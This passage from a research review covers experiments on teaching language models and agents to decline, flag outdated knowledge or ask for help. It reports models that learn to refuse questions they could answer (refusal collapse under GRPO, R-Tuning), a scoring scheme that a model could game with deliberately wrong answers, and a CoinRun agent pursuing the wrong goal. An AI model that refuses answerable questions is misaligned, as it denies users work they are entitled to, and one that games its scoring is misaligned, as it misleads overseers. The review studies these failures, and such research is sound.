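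The same system could send the flagged questions to a person, but nobody has tested this with the probe. Referring one question in five would be a heavy load for most offices. Elbadry and colleagues chose the posts in the test partly because they change hands often, so a larger share of the requests for help would be needless in ordinary use.

### Larger models and other kinds of change

The six models have between 2 and 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on anything larger. The problem persists at moderately larger sizes. In *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026), models judged their own answers to multiple-choice questions. OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public, correctly judged 80% to 84% of its answers when the material was in its training data, but only 53% to 55% when the questions concerned later events.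 The later questions were unusually hard, because Ye and colleagues kept only those that three sizes of the model all failed without answer options.

It is unclear whether the drift signal would be as easy to find in such models. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) studies a related signal, which separates facts a model knows from facts it doesn't. The signal's AUROC was 0.953 in Llama 3.1 8B, 0.923 in Gemma 4 12B and 0.890 in Gemma 4 31B. Three models from two families are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no reason to assume that simple probes work better as models grow.

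Larger models can at least use information about change when someone supplies it. Ahmed and colleagues gave models an old recommendation and asked the same question as of two dates, one before the recommendation lapsed and one after. When the prompt didn't say when the recommendation had lapsed, Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B gave the old answer just 12 and 14 percentage points less often for the later date. When the prompt did say, Qwen switched to the new answer in all 50 cases and Llama in 47 or 50, depending on the format. The researchers also swapped the activations at the date between the two versions of a prompt, and the models' preferences shifted with the activations. The models used an expiry date stated in the prompt, so these results don't show whether they would use a signal that exists only in their activations.

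Elbadry and colleagues extended their test to 18 kinds of fact, including titles, corporate structure and media affiliations. The average AUROC, with each kind weighted equally, was 0.88. It fell to 0.82 when they tested a probe on a kind of fact left out of its training, and to 0.79 when they trained on the original four kinds and tested on the other 14. The signal partly carries over to new kinds of fact, but all 18 kinds are recorded in a public database. They leave software, legislation and medical guidelines to later work.

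The probe is also weaker for facts that people rarely write about with dates. The researchers counted how often each fact's holders appeared near a year or a word such as "former" in a large public text collection, which stood in for the models' training data. The AUROC was 0.945 for the quarter of facts with the most such mentions and 0.782 for the quarter with the fewest. An obscure local office is therefore a harder case than a national government, and a company's internal rules would probably be harder still.

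Not knowing the exact cutoff is less of a problem. When the researchers assumed they knew it only to within a year either way, they had to discard the 29% of training facts whose labels became ambiguous, but the AUROC on the 18 kinds of fact fell only from 0.88 to 0.84.

A more serious limit is that developers must already know about many changes before they can train a probe to detect others. They have to wait for facts to change after the cutoff, collect the new answers and train a separate probe for each model. The probe reflects the kinds of change in that period, and it can go out of date too. Elbadry and colleagues tested theirs on new facts but not on a later period. For the manager's refund rule, there may be no earlier examples to train on, and because the manager announced it over lunch, the model's activations are unlikely to contain any sign of it.

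## Training experiments: rewarding models for declining to answer

A drift probe leaves the model unchanged and relies on other software to act on the warning. Developers can instead train the model to reply "I don't know" when it is likely to be wrong, and treat that reply as a cue to search or ask a person. Most experiments with this training use questions that are hard for the model, not questions whose answers have changed. They are still relevant because a model that can't learn when to decline hard questions is unlikely to learn when to decline questions about facts that have changed.

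### Why ordinary scoring teaches guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that models guess because developers train and test them with scoring that rewards guessing. The usual scoring gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while declining earns 0, so a model scores best by always guessing.

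In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) produced this effect directly. They trained two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on 19,200 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, and rewarded the models only for right answers. Qwen declined about a third of the test questions before this training and none afterwards. It gave more right answers, but also many more wrong ones.

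Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses k, a model with a probability p of being right can expect

p − (1 − p)k

from answering. This is positive when p > k/(1 + k). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, a developer sets k = t/(1 − t). The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 0.5, 3 for a threshold of 0.75 and 19 for a threshold of 0.95.

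This is Chow's rule in another form. With a penalty of 19, a wrong answer scores 20 points less than a right one and declining scores 1 point less, the same 20-to-1 ratio as the earlier values of 100 and 5. Kalai and colleagues also recommend stating the penalty in the instructions, so that a model can take more risks when errors matter less.

### From relabelled answers to a three-way reward

An earlier method, R-Tuning (Zhang et al., 2024), uses imitation instead of rewards. Researchers ask the model the training questions, replace the reference answer with "I don't know" wherever the model is wrong, and then train it on the edited set. An and Xu (2025) divide questions the same way in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, calling a question "known" if the starting model answers it correctly and "unknown" if it doesn't.

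TruthRL, by Wei and colleagues (2025), rewards the model's own replies instead. A right answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1, so the threshold is 0.5. The training method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes a group of replies to each question. Each reply then gets an advantage,

A = (r − r̄) / s,

where r is its reward, r̄ is the average reward in the group and s is the standard deviation. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and replies with a negative advantage less likely.

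Gao and colleagues reran both methods on their two models. The table shows the results on Natural Questions, along with those of their own method, KARL.

| Training | Llama: right | Llama: declined | Llama: wrong | Qwen: right | Qwen: declined | Qwen: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% |
| Reward for right answers only | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% | 37.0% | 0.0% | 63.0% |
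| R-Tuning | 24.8% | 56.8% | 18.4% | 9.3% | 87.4% | 3.3% |
| Three-way reward (TruthRL) | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% |

The three-way reward removed about four-fifths of Llama's wrong answers and only a tenth of its right ones, but it removed almost half of Qwen's right answers. R-Tuning did worse on Llama, and it also made the model decline questions that it had no need to decline. Before R-Tuning, Llama correctly answered 81.7% of a set of multiple-choice science questions. Afterward, it declined 87.8% of them.

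The reward for declining, r, doesn't have to be 0. If right and wrong answers still earn 1 and −1, answering has the higher expected reward when the probability p of being right is above (1 + r)/2. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tried several values of r on medical exam questions with four options, using Qwen3 4B and IBM's Granite 3.3 2B.

| Reward for declining | Threshold | Granite: declined | Qwen3: declined |
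|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 100% | 41% |

At a threshold of 0.25, even a random guess among four options is worth making, so both models were right to answer everything. At 0.65, Qwen3 got 82% of the questions it answered correct, up from 71% before training. Granite declined every question. It had got about 45% correct before training, so it probably had a better than 65% chance on some questions and should have kept answering those. The test had only about 100 questions, but a difference between 7% and 100% is too large to be due to chance.

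### How a model learns to decline everything

Gao and colleagues traced this kind of failure to the way GRPO compares replies. Suppose a model writes eight replies to a hard question, six of them wrong and two of them "I don't know". Under the three-way reward, the average reward is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The advantage is therefore about +1.7 for each "I don't know" and about −0.6 for each wrong answer.

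Training on this group makes the model decline more, which is reasonable for this question. But early in training, most of the groups from which the models could learn about declining contained only wrong answers and refusals. Changing the penalty doesn't weaken the effect. If wrong answers earned −3, the penalty and the standard deviation would both triple, so the advantages would be the same. They would also be the same if declining earned −0.5, as long as wrong answers earned less.

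Since one network handles every question, the model also starts declining questions it could answer. If all eight replies are "I don't know", every reward is 0 and no reply is better than the average, so the model has nothing to learn from. In one of Gao and colleagues' runs, which used small batches of 64, the model soon began declining every question and continued to do so.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) showed in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that a model can stop answering questions it would still get right. They trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard questions, and the first word of each reply determined whether the model answered or declined. On 500 other easy questions, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. When the researchers forced the model to answer these questions,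 it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

A control experiment removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000. The hard questions had therefore taught the model to decline the easy ones. Che and colleagues used a training method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so dividing by it can't be the only cause of collapse.

Their explanation starts with a number v that the network computes from the question and that determines the probability of answering, σ(v). If q is the chance that the answer is right, the reward changes v in proportion to

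σ′(v) · [(1 + k)q − k], where σ′(v) = σ(v)(1 − σ(v)).

The part in square brackets is the expected score from answering. It is negative for hard questions, so training on them lowers v. Because the network computes v for all questions with the same weights, v falls for easy questions too.

Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, but it limits the damage less as the model answers less often, because its effect on v is also proportional to σ′(v). When the model answers half the time, σ′(v) is 0.25. When it answers one time in a thousand, σ′(v) is about 0.001, so the reward and the drift penalty both affect v about 250 times less. The model then stays near the point where it declines everything. On a chart, this can look like progress, because the average reward rises from a negative number towards zero as the model declines more often.

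Che and colleagues prove that this can happen only if answering every question would lose points on average and the decision to answer depends on weights shared across questions. If each question had its own v, the model would come close to following Chow's rule. The first condition is easy to meet on hard material. On AA-Omniscience, a 2025 knowledge test that deducts one point per error, at least 33 of the more than 36 leading models scored below zero.

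Collapse isn't always permanent. One run with the 7-billion-parameter version of the model collapsed by step 10, answered almost nothing for about 6,000 steps, and recovered between steps 6,300 and 7,900. Che and colleagues chose their mixture of questions so that answering everything would lose points. They suggest that TruthRL avoided runaway refusal in its original experiments because its training questions may not have met that condition.

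GRPO causes another problem once a model declines almost everything. In a group of eight with one answer and seven refusals, the answer's advantage is +2.6 if it is right and −2.6 if it is wrong, whatever the size of the penalty for a wrong answer. Training then favours answering whenever the model is right more than half the time. If a developer had set a penalty of 4.5 so that the model would answer only with at least an 82% chance of being right, the model would still learn to answer questions on which it had a 60% chance, and would lose points on average.

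### Changing the reward to prevent collapse

KARL bases the reward for declining on whether any reply in the group answers the question correctly. If at least one does, the question counts as solvable, and declining and answering wrongly both earn −1. If none does, declining earns +1 and a wrong answer earns −1.

Gao and colleagues also divide the training into two stages. In the first stage, half of the questions use the ordinary scoring, which gives 0 to both wrong answers and refusals, so a group containing only these has no effect on training. This lets the model improve its answers before it learns to decline. The second stage uses the KARL reward for every question. When the first stage used only the ordinary scoring, the model stopped declining and never started again, because it produced no refusals for the second stage to reward.

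Jha and colleagues had the same difficulty with open-ended mathematics problems. Granite declined only 0.03% of them before training and none after training with rewards. Imitation training on a set in which a random 30% of the answers said "I don't know" gave it some refusals for the rewards to reinforce. Its wrong answers then fell from 54% to 26%, but its right answers also fell, from 46% to 35%.

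Gao and colleagues rank KARL first by a combined reliability score, but whether it beats the three-way reward depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. For Llama, KARL gave 7.8 percentage points more right answers than the three-way reward and 5.2 points more wrong ones. It therefore scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is below 1.5, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 60%. For Qwen the break-even penalty is about 0.75, so the three-way reward does better even at its own penalty of 1. A hospital that wanted answers only above 90% confidence would be better off with the more cautious models.

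The definition of "solvable" probably explains part of this. A model with a 10% chance of being right on each attempt has a 57% chance of getting at least one right answer in a group of eight attempts, and the reward then discourages declining. KARL's advantage is clearer on unfamiliar material. On biomedical questions, the three-way reward lowered Llama's share of right answers from 55.8% to 39.0%, while KARL raised it to 57.7%.

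Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, keep the three-way reward and adjust only the advantage of refusals. They add 1 − 2p̂ to each refusal's advantage, where p̂ is the share of attempted answers that are right. In a group with four right answers, two wrong ones and two refusals, p̂ is 0.67, and each refusal's advantage falls from −0.30 to −0.63. Changing the reward for refusals instead would shift the group average and weaken the signal for right answers. When Pan and colleagues tried this, accuracy fell by 0.76 percentage points.

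This adjustment makes a model less likely to decline easy questions, but it doesn't remove the imbalance that Gao and colleagues found. In a group of six wrong answers and two refusals, p̂ is 0, so each refusal gains another point and its advantage rises from 1.7 to 2.7. The benefit was also small. When Pan and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on AbstentionBench, the test of unanswerable questions described earlier, their method had a higher F1 (which combines precision and recall) than the plain three-way reward on 17 of 31 sets of questions, and higher accuracy on 11 of 24. Each result comes from a single training run, so an advantage this narrow could easily be due to chance.

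### Training on stated confidence

Che and colleagues recommend training models without the option to decline. The model answers every question and reports its confidence c, a number between 0 and 1. When people use the model, software withholds any answer whose confidence is below the chosen threshold.

The reward for the confidence report is based on the Brier score,

1 − (Y − c)²,

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability q of being right, the expected reward is highest when c equals q, so the model does best by reporting its true chances. No option to decline means no point at which the learning signal disappears because the model has stopped answering.

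The Brier score alone would reward a deliberately wrong answer more than an honest but uncertain attempt. A model that is right 30% of the time and reports 0.3 has an expected score of 0.79 points, but if it gave an answer that was certainly wrong and reported 0, it would get the full point. Che and colleagues therefore add a reward for right answers and prove that its weight has to be above 1. With a weight of 2, the honest attempt has an expected score of 1.39, while the deliberate error still earns 1.

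*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani et al., 2025) had already combined a reward for correctness with a Brier score on stated confidence. Che and colleagues' analysis helps explain why this avoids the collapse that occurs when the model can decline to answer.

In the paper's own experiments, the confidence method worked on the same mixture of questions that had caused the collapse. The share of questions the 1.5B model would answer rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. In a single run, the 7B model reached 98% and 94% on the same two measures. The confidence figures came from a simple classifier applied to the model's activations, not from the text of its replies, so the experiments don't show that a model can learn to state its confidence reliably in words.

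A comparison by Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, also supports separating the answer from the decision to release it. They used Qwen3 14B and error-penalized scoring with thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. Four versions of reinforcement learning, each run three times, gave no consistent improvement, although each run used only 504 questions.

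They then left the answering model unchanged and trained a second copy to judge whether a proposed answer was right. The baseline was the original model's judgment of its own answers, recalibrated on 500 questions. On trivia questions, the trained judge raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among released answers from 23.0% to 14.5%.

The same judge did badly on Natural Questions. It beat the baseline but scored lower than it would have by declining every question. It had been trained on trivia, and the researchers did not recalibrate it for Natural Questions. Both collections consist of short factual questions with fixed answers, so a shift from current facts to outdated ones could well be harder to handle.

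### Invented histories with a stated cutoff

In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave small models a passage to consult and trained them on questions about who held a position or was in a relationship at a given time. One question was who the actress Anna Karina was married to from 1966 to 1967. She had divorced in 1965, so the right reply was "No Answer", but GPT-4o named Pierre Fabre.

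The reward scheme gives 2 points for a fully right answer, 1 for correctly replying "No Answer", and 0 for a wrong answer or a needless refusal. After imitation training and then reinforcement learning, a model with 1.5 billion parameters had a rate of exactly right answers 3.5 percentage points higher than GPT-4o's on the easier questions and 5.8 points higher on the harder ones. It also recognised unanswerable questions better after reinforcement learning than after imitation training alone. But the passage contains all the clues, so the model learns to check dates in a text rather than to doubt its own knowledge.

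Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, came closer by inventing future events. Their main aim was to teach models new facts. Real news is a poor test of this, because newer models soon have it in their training data. Falsified facts conflict with other things the model has learned. For example, the claim that the United Kingdom is in Oceania conflicts with the country's place in European football.

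They therefore had a language model write fictional events for 2030 to 2035, using real database entries as patterns, and people checked and corrected them. The 41 resulting events include typhoons, a British election and a football World Cup with its players and referees. The events are consistent with one another, so a typhoon can cause a flood, but no two disasters happen at the same place and time.

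Training starts with invented news articles about the events. The model then learns from pairs of replies to the same question, one marked as better, through direct preference optimization, a method that raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one. When the question is about a fact the model has been taught, the better reply contains reasoning that leads to the new answer, while the worse reply gives the old answer, makes something up or declines needlessly.

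In another 40% of the pairs about these events, the better reply declines to answer and the worse one confidently invents an answer. Some of these questions are about details that the articles never mention, such as the temperature on the day of a disaster. Others are about other invented events that the model has never read about. About half of those events have dates between 2030 and 2035, and the better reply says that the model has no record of the event. The rest have dates in 2036 or later, and the better reply says that they fall after the model's cutoff of December 2035.

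After learning 542 facts, the three models correctly answered 65% to 79% of questions about the invented events. Methods that put the facts in the prompt averaged 54% to 63%, partly because the models often declined to reason about an event's consequences. A separate test measured how often the models declined to answer 258 unanswerable questions.

| Model | Before training | After training on the invented events | After further general training |
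|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.0% | 69.0% | 83.3% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 77.1% | 62.8% | 65.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 66.7% | 72.5% | 74.8% |

Llama improved by only six questions, and OLMo became clearly worse. Training on the invented events made both models decline less often, even though 40% of the pairs taught them to decline. Learning many new facts about a period may make a model more willing to answer other questions about that period.

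The order of training also mattered. In a smaller experiment with 150 facts, Zheng and colleagues switched between the event pairs and general training data at every step, and Llama got 90% of the answerable questions right but declined only 3% of the unanswerable ones. When they switched every 100 steps instead, it got 78% right and declined 83%.

The unanswerable questions also test only part of what a model would need. A model can tell that a question is unanswerable from a date of 2036 or later, as it could from the impossible dates in the tests described earlier. The questions about events from 2030 to 2035 are a better test, but they use names that are new to the model, whereas obsolete beliefs usually involve familiar names. The training pairs include an outdated answer only where the model has already been taught its replacement, so the model learns to correct those particular beliefs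 but doesn't practise suspecting that others are outdated.

Researchers could use the invented world to run the missing test. They could teach a model who was mayor of a city in 2035, have a new mayor take office in 2037 without telling the model, and then ask it in 2038 who the mayor is. The better reply would name the 2035 mayor and give that date, or say that someone should check.

### Telling a model to respect a date

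Giving a model a knowledge cutoff in its instructions takes much less compute than training it. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) introduced this as a way to test forecasts on past events without letting the model use what happened next. A typical instruction is to assume a cutoff of 31 December 2020.

*Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models comply. The table shows how often three models answered as if they had no later knowledge. The middle column is for questions that ask about an event directly, and the right-hand column is for questions about something that a later event affected.

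| Model | Questions about an event | Questions about its consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 65% | 51% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 62% |

The models did worse on questions about consequences because those questions don't name the event the models are supposed to ignore. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step lowered its score on these questions from 51% to 25%, perhaps because it recalled the later event while reasoning. Asking it to restate its cutoff and then recall relevant facts with their dates raised the score to 66%.

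A prompted cutoff affects which of its knowledge a model uses, but it can't supply knowledge of what has changed since training ended. It may help a model decline questions with explicit later dates, as Zheng and colleagues' training does. But a model that can't reliably trace the consequences of an event it knows about will probably have even more trouble working out which of its beliefs an unknown event has made obsolete.

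### Whether declining carries over to obsolete beliefs

The decisive test would train a model to decline hard questions, then ask it, without giving dates, about facts that had changed since its cutoff and similar facts that had not. It would compare the model's responses with those it gave before learning to decline. If the training was useful, the model would decline more questions about the changed facts without declining many more about the unchanged ones.

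Pan and colleagues came closest to this. They trained models on 656 factual questions and tested them on AbstentionBench, including its FreshQA questions about recently changed facts. With their method, Llama 3.1 8B declined 75% of the questions about changed facts, and 74% of its refusals were appropriate. With R-Tuning it declined 66%, so the choice of method made some difference. But the comparison doesn't include the models before training, so it can't show whether learning to decline hard questions helped at all. Also, as discussed earlier, some facts labeled unchanged may have changed since the model's cutoff.

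The experiments by Gao, Jha, Che, Terven and their colleagues test models on other hard questions, sometimes from another subject, but not on facts that have changed. Zhou and colleagues test how models read a supplied passage, Zheng and colleagues test models on events they don't know about, and Asai and colleagues test whether a model can ignore what it knows. In all of these experiments, the model at most learns to decline to answer. Other researchers train agents to ask people better questions.

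These methods may transfer poorly to outdated knowledge. They teach a model to decline questions where its attempts often fail, but an obsolete belief often produces no visible failures in training. If a developer's reference answers are as old as the model's knowledge, training even rewards the obsolete belief. For example, grading against answers from 2022 would give a model a point for naming Tom Wolf, who left office in January 2023, as governor of Pennsylvania, and nothing for saying "I don't know".

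Updating the reference answers wouldn't necessarily help. If the model names Wolf in all eight replies, each reply earns −1, the advantages are all zero, and the model learns nothing from the question under GRPO. A reward based on stated confidence should work better, because the replies could earn different scores as long as their confidence varied. The model would then learn to be less sure about this governor. To become less sure about other offices that had changed hands, without becoming less sure about every officeholder, it would have to use something like the separate internal signal for changed facts. None of these experiments tests whether training can teach it to do that.

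## Experiments with game-playing agents and robots in changed environments

The training experiments varied the questions a model had to answer, but with games and robots, researchers can change the environment itself after training and see whether an agent asks for help before it makes a mistake. Most of the game-playing agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which a network adjusts its actions to earn more reward. These agents are convenient to test because researchers know exactly what changed and no later information can have leaked into the training.

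### The coin that moved

The best-known example uses CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well agents cope with new levels. The agent starts at the far left and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on video-game levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. They call this goal misgeneralization, where an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them for a goal its designers did not intend. In training, running right and getting the coin had always earned the same reward,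 so the reward did not favour the intended goal over running right. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there.

The agent's score can hide this failure. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The standard agent mostly picked up the coin in passing and did not seek it out.

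More varied training can prevent the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent did much better when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could handle coins anywhere. But a maze-running agent kept using location as a guide until its prize had appeared across quite a large region in training. Designers also have to think of a change before they can include it in training, and asking for help is meant for changes nobody thought of.

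### When the agent asked for help

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether asking for help could make up for an agent having learned the wrong goal. They trained one agent on ordinary CoinRun levels and a second, the expert, on levels with the coin moved. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with the coin moved. Whenever it asked for help, the expert chose its action for that step.

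Five of the triggers used the agent's uncertainty about what to do. At each step, the network gives every possible action a raw score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. The agent then picks an action at random according to these probabilities. Depending on the trigger, the agent asked for help when the highest probability, the highest logit, the chosen action's probability, or the chosen action's logit was too low, or when the entropy of the probabilities was too high.

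The other two triggers used an anomaly detector called Deep SVDD. It trains a network to map familiar observations into the smallest possible sphere, then scores new observations by their distance from the centre. One version took the raw screen image as input, and the other took the features from the second-to-last layer of the agent's network.

Trinh and colleagues set no penalty for asking for help. They tried many thresholds for each trigger and plotted the average reward against the share of steps on which the agent asked. All five uncertainty triggers did better than never asking, even when the agent asked very rarely, and they did not differ significantly from each other.

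However, the agent timed its requests poorly. It mostly asked when it reached the far wall, after it had already passed the coin, and rarely when it came across the coin in the middle of a level. The rate of requests also suggests that it missed the change. Trinh and colleagues set the thresholds using the agent's uncertainty on ordinary levels, and a threshold at the 20th percentile led to requests on very close to 20% of steps in the changed levels, so the agent seems to have been about as confident as before.

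Asking at random, with a fixed probability at every step, clearly outperformed the uncertainty triggers and did about as well as the anomaly detectors. Trinh and colleagues suspect that this is because random requests also come early in a level, when the expert can still guide the agent to the coin. If help would make a difference on ten steps near the coin, an agent that asks on a random 20% of steps has an 89% chance of asking at least once during those ten, while an agent that asks only at the wall has no chance of doing so.

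The same effect may explain the results of the better of the two anomaly detectors, which used the agent's internal features. It asked for help throughout the level, and the researchers found no correlation between its requests and the appearance of the coin. A trigger can therefore improve results without detecting anything relevant, and the only way to find this out is to compare it with asking at random at the same rate.

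### Whether the agent registered the coin

To find out how much better a trigger could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two reference policies directly on the changed levels. At each step, these policies chose between the agent's action and the expert's. Both did far better than any of the triggers, and better than the expert playing alone. Developers couldn't use these policies in practice, because they can't train on a change that hasn't happened yet.

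The policy given the screen asked for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy given only the agent's internal features asked on 6.1% of steps when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. This second policy tended to ask near ledges, where many of the coins lay, which was a good way to get them without locating them.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state did not represent the coin at all. The evidence is good but indirect. A policy that could detect the coin from those features would have benefited from using it, but training might have settled on the ledge strategy before the policy learned to use a fainter sign of the coin. Training a classifier to detect the coin from the features would test the conclusion more directly.

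An earlier result from Langosco and colleagues supports the conclusion. They tested their agent's critic, the part that estimates future reward, on 950 images from different stages of a level. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, but a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. In training, the coin was always next to the end wall, so the agent could predict its reward without detecting the coin.

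This problem is harder than the one in the drift-probe experiments, where the models' activations contained information about changed facts that was missing from their answers. If the agent's features leave out the coin, no threshold or probe applied to those features can detect that the coin has moved. The theorems on mentors avoid this problem by assuming a measure of distance that places situations far apart when they differ in important ways.

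Some changes are much easier to detect. Zhao (2026), in *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard*, made the torso of a simulated walking figure three to eight times as heavy. A detector distinguished the changed conditions from normal ones with an AUROC of at least 0.99, even at weights not used to set it up. A heavier torso affects every movement, while a coin takes up only a few pixels. Zhao's detector also used features from a network trained to predict what would happen next. These features may retain details that a network trained only for reward would discard.

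Detecting a change was not enough for the controller to walk well with the extra weight. With the torso three times as heavy, its average return (the total reward in one attempt) was only 26.4. Zhao's best method, which learned separate corrections for each kind of change, added 5 to 7 points. Eight methods for distinguishing familiar kinds of change from new ones performed close to chance, with AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.67. An agent in this position has good reason to ask for help, although Zhao's experiments did not include anyone it could ask.

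### YRC-Bench: asking an expert for the first time

One game can't show which trigger for asking works best in general, so *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 ways of producing a policy for when to ask for help. It trained and tested more than 2,600 policies in 19 environments. The test is called YRC-Bench, after "yield and request control", and the journal version of the paper is titled *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025).

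Three of the environments are grid puzzles, eleven are video games and five are simulated robot tasks. In one puzzle, the agent learns to find a key and open a door on a 5-by-5 grid, then has to do it on an 8-by-8 grid. The games become harder after training, and the robot tasks introduce objects with new shapes and colours. CoinRun is one of the games, but here the coin stays where it was and only the difficulty changes. These tests therefore examine agents that lack the skill for a new situation more than agents that skilfully pursue an outdated goal.

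The agent, called the novice, never meets the expert during training. After the change, a separate policy decides at each step which of them acts. When the expert acts, the score for that step is

r = R − αR̄,

where R is the reward from the game, R̄ is the average reward per step that the expert earns alone, and α is the price of help, between 0 and 1. If an expert earns 10 points in 100 steps, R̄ is 0.1. At an α of 0.5, each step by the expert then costs 0.05 points, and leaving the whole game to the expert earns 5 points. Danesh and colleagues tested each policy at several prices and combined the results.

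Choosing a threshold for asking for help is difficult without an expert to practise with. Danesh and colleagues therefore trained a deliberately weaker version of the novice and let it play the original levels, with the fully trained novice standing in for the expert. They kept the threshold that worked best. A method tuned this way performed best in 14 of the 19 environments. In the other five, a fixed rule did best, such as always asking or tossing a coin at every step to decide whether to ask.

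The rehearsal depends on knowing roughly how badly the novice will do after the change, so that the weaker version can imitate it, but nobody knows this before a structural break. The researchers also left out environments where they couldn't produce a suitable weaker version. The rehearsal had worked poorly in many of those, so the result of 14 out of 19 probably overstates how well it works.

No method was the best in more than three environments. Asking at random, with a probability chosen in the rehearsal, again did better than more sophisticated methods in several environments. Triggers based on the novice's action scores clearly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments, although Deep SVDD had done better in the experiment with moved coins. The best trigger evidently depends on the kind of change, but a developer who doesn't know what change to expect can't choose on that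 basis.

Danesh and colleagues also looked for the weakest part of the process. Choosing thresholds with full knowledge of the test conditions made little difference in most environments, but replacing the thresholds with a neural network trained on the test conditions brought large gains in 10 of the 19. They conclude that a threshold on a single score is too simple a rule. They may be right, but the network had also practised with the real expert in the changed environment, so its gains may have come partly or wholly from having seen the change rather than from using a more flexible rule.

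Simple triggers came close to these reference policies in three environments, including a puzzle where stepping into lava ends the game. The triggers did much worse in the robot tasks. In the robot task with the smallest gap, packing pairs of objects into boxes, the best trigger scored 0.73 and the worst reference policy scored 0.83. In 15 of the 19 environments, reference policies given the raw observations did better than those given only the novice's internal features or action probabilities. The blind spot that Trinh and colleagues found may therefore be common.

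### Robots that ask

Physical robots must also deal with people's instructions, which are often ambiguous. If there are two bowls on the counter, a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave might choose the metal one. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) used this example to introduce KnowNo, an early system that lets a robot controlled by a language model ask which option a person means.

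KnowNo has the model propose several next steps and rate its confidence in each. It then uses conformal prediction, a statistical method, to set a confidence threshold from examples with known answers. The right option will clear this threshold in at least a chosen share of new cases, such as 85%. If exactly one option clears the threshold, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks a person.

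In one experiment, a robot arm using KnowNo sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes. It succeeded in 74% of trials, close to the target of 75%, compared with 38% without help, but it asked at least one question in 92% of trials. A simpler method asked in every trial. Ren and colleagues report that KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less help than the alternatives across all their experiments.

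As with Geifman and El-Yaniv's method, the guarantee holds only if new situations resemble the examples. It also requires faithful answers from the person. If the person's tastes reverse after the researchers set the threshold, the robot may act on the old preference without asking. KnowNo is therefore better suited to ambiguous instructions than to structural breaks.

Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025), in *INSIGHT*, trained a trigger for help requests in a different kind of robot model, one that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. The model outputs each movement as a series of tokens, much as a language model outputs text. A small second network takes four measures of uncertainty for each token and predicts whether the robot needs help at that step. It was trained on labels from a person who watched a robot arm attempt tasks in a toy kitchen, such as putting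 corn in a pot, and marked the steps that did not contribute to the task. Another version needed less labelling because it learned only from whether each attempt succeeded.

The researchers tested the trigger on 160 attempts in familiar arrangements and 469 in which they had moved or turned objects or introduced new ones. They compared it with conformal methods that put a threshold on a single measure of uncertainty. The table shows the F1 scores. The per-step scores for always asking follow approximately from the error rates that Karli and colleagues report.

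| Test | Trigger trained on marked steps | Best conformal method | Always asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar arrangements, by step | 0.78 | 0.45 | about 0.43 |
| Changed arrangements, by step | 0.53 | 0.56 | about 0.60 |
| Familiar arrangements, by attempt | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
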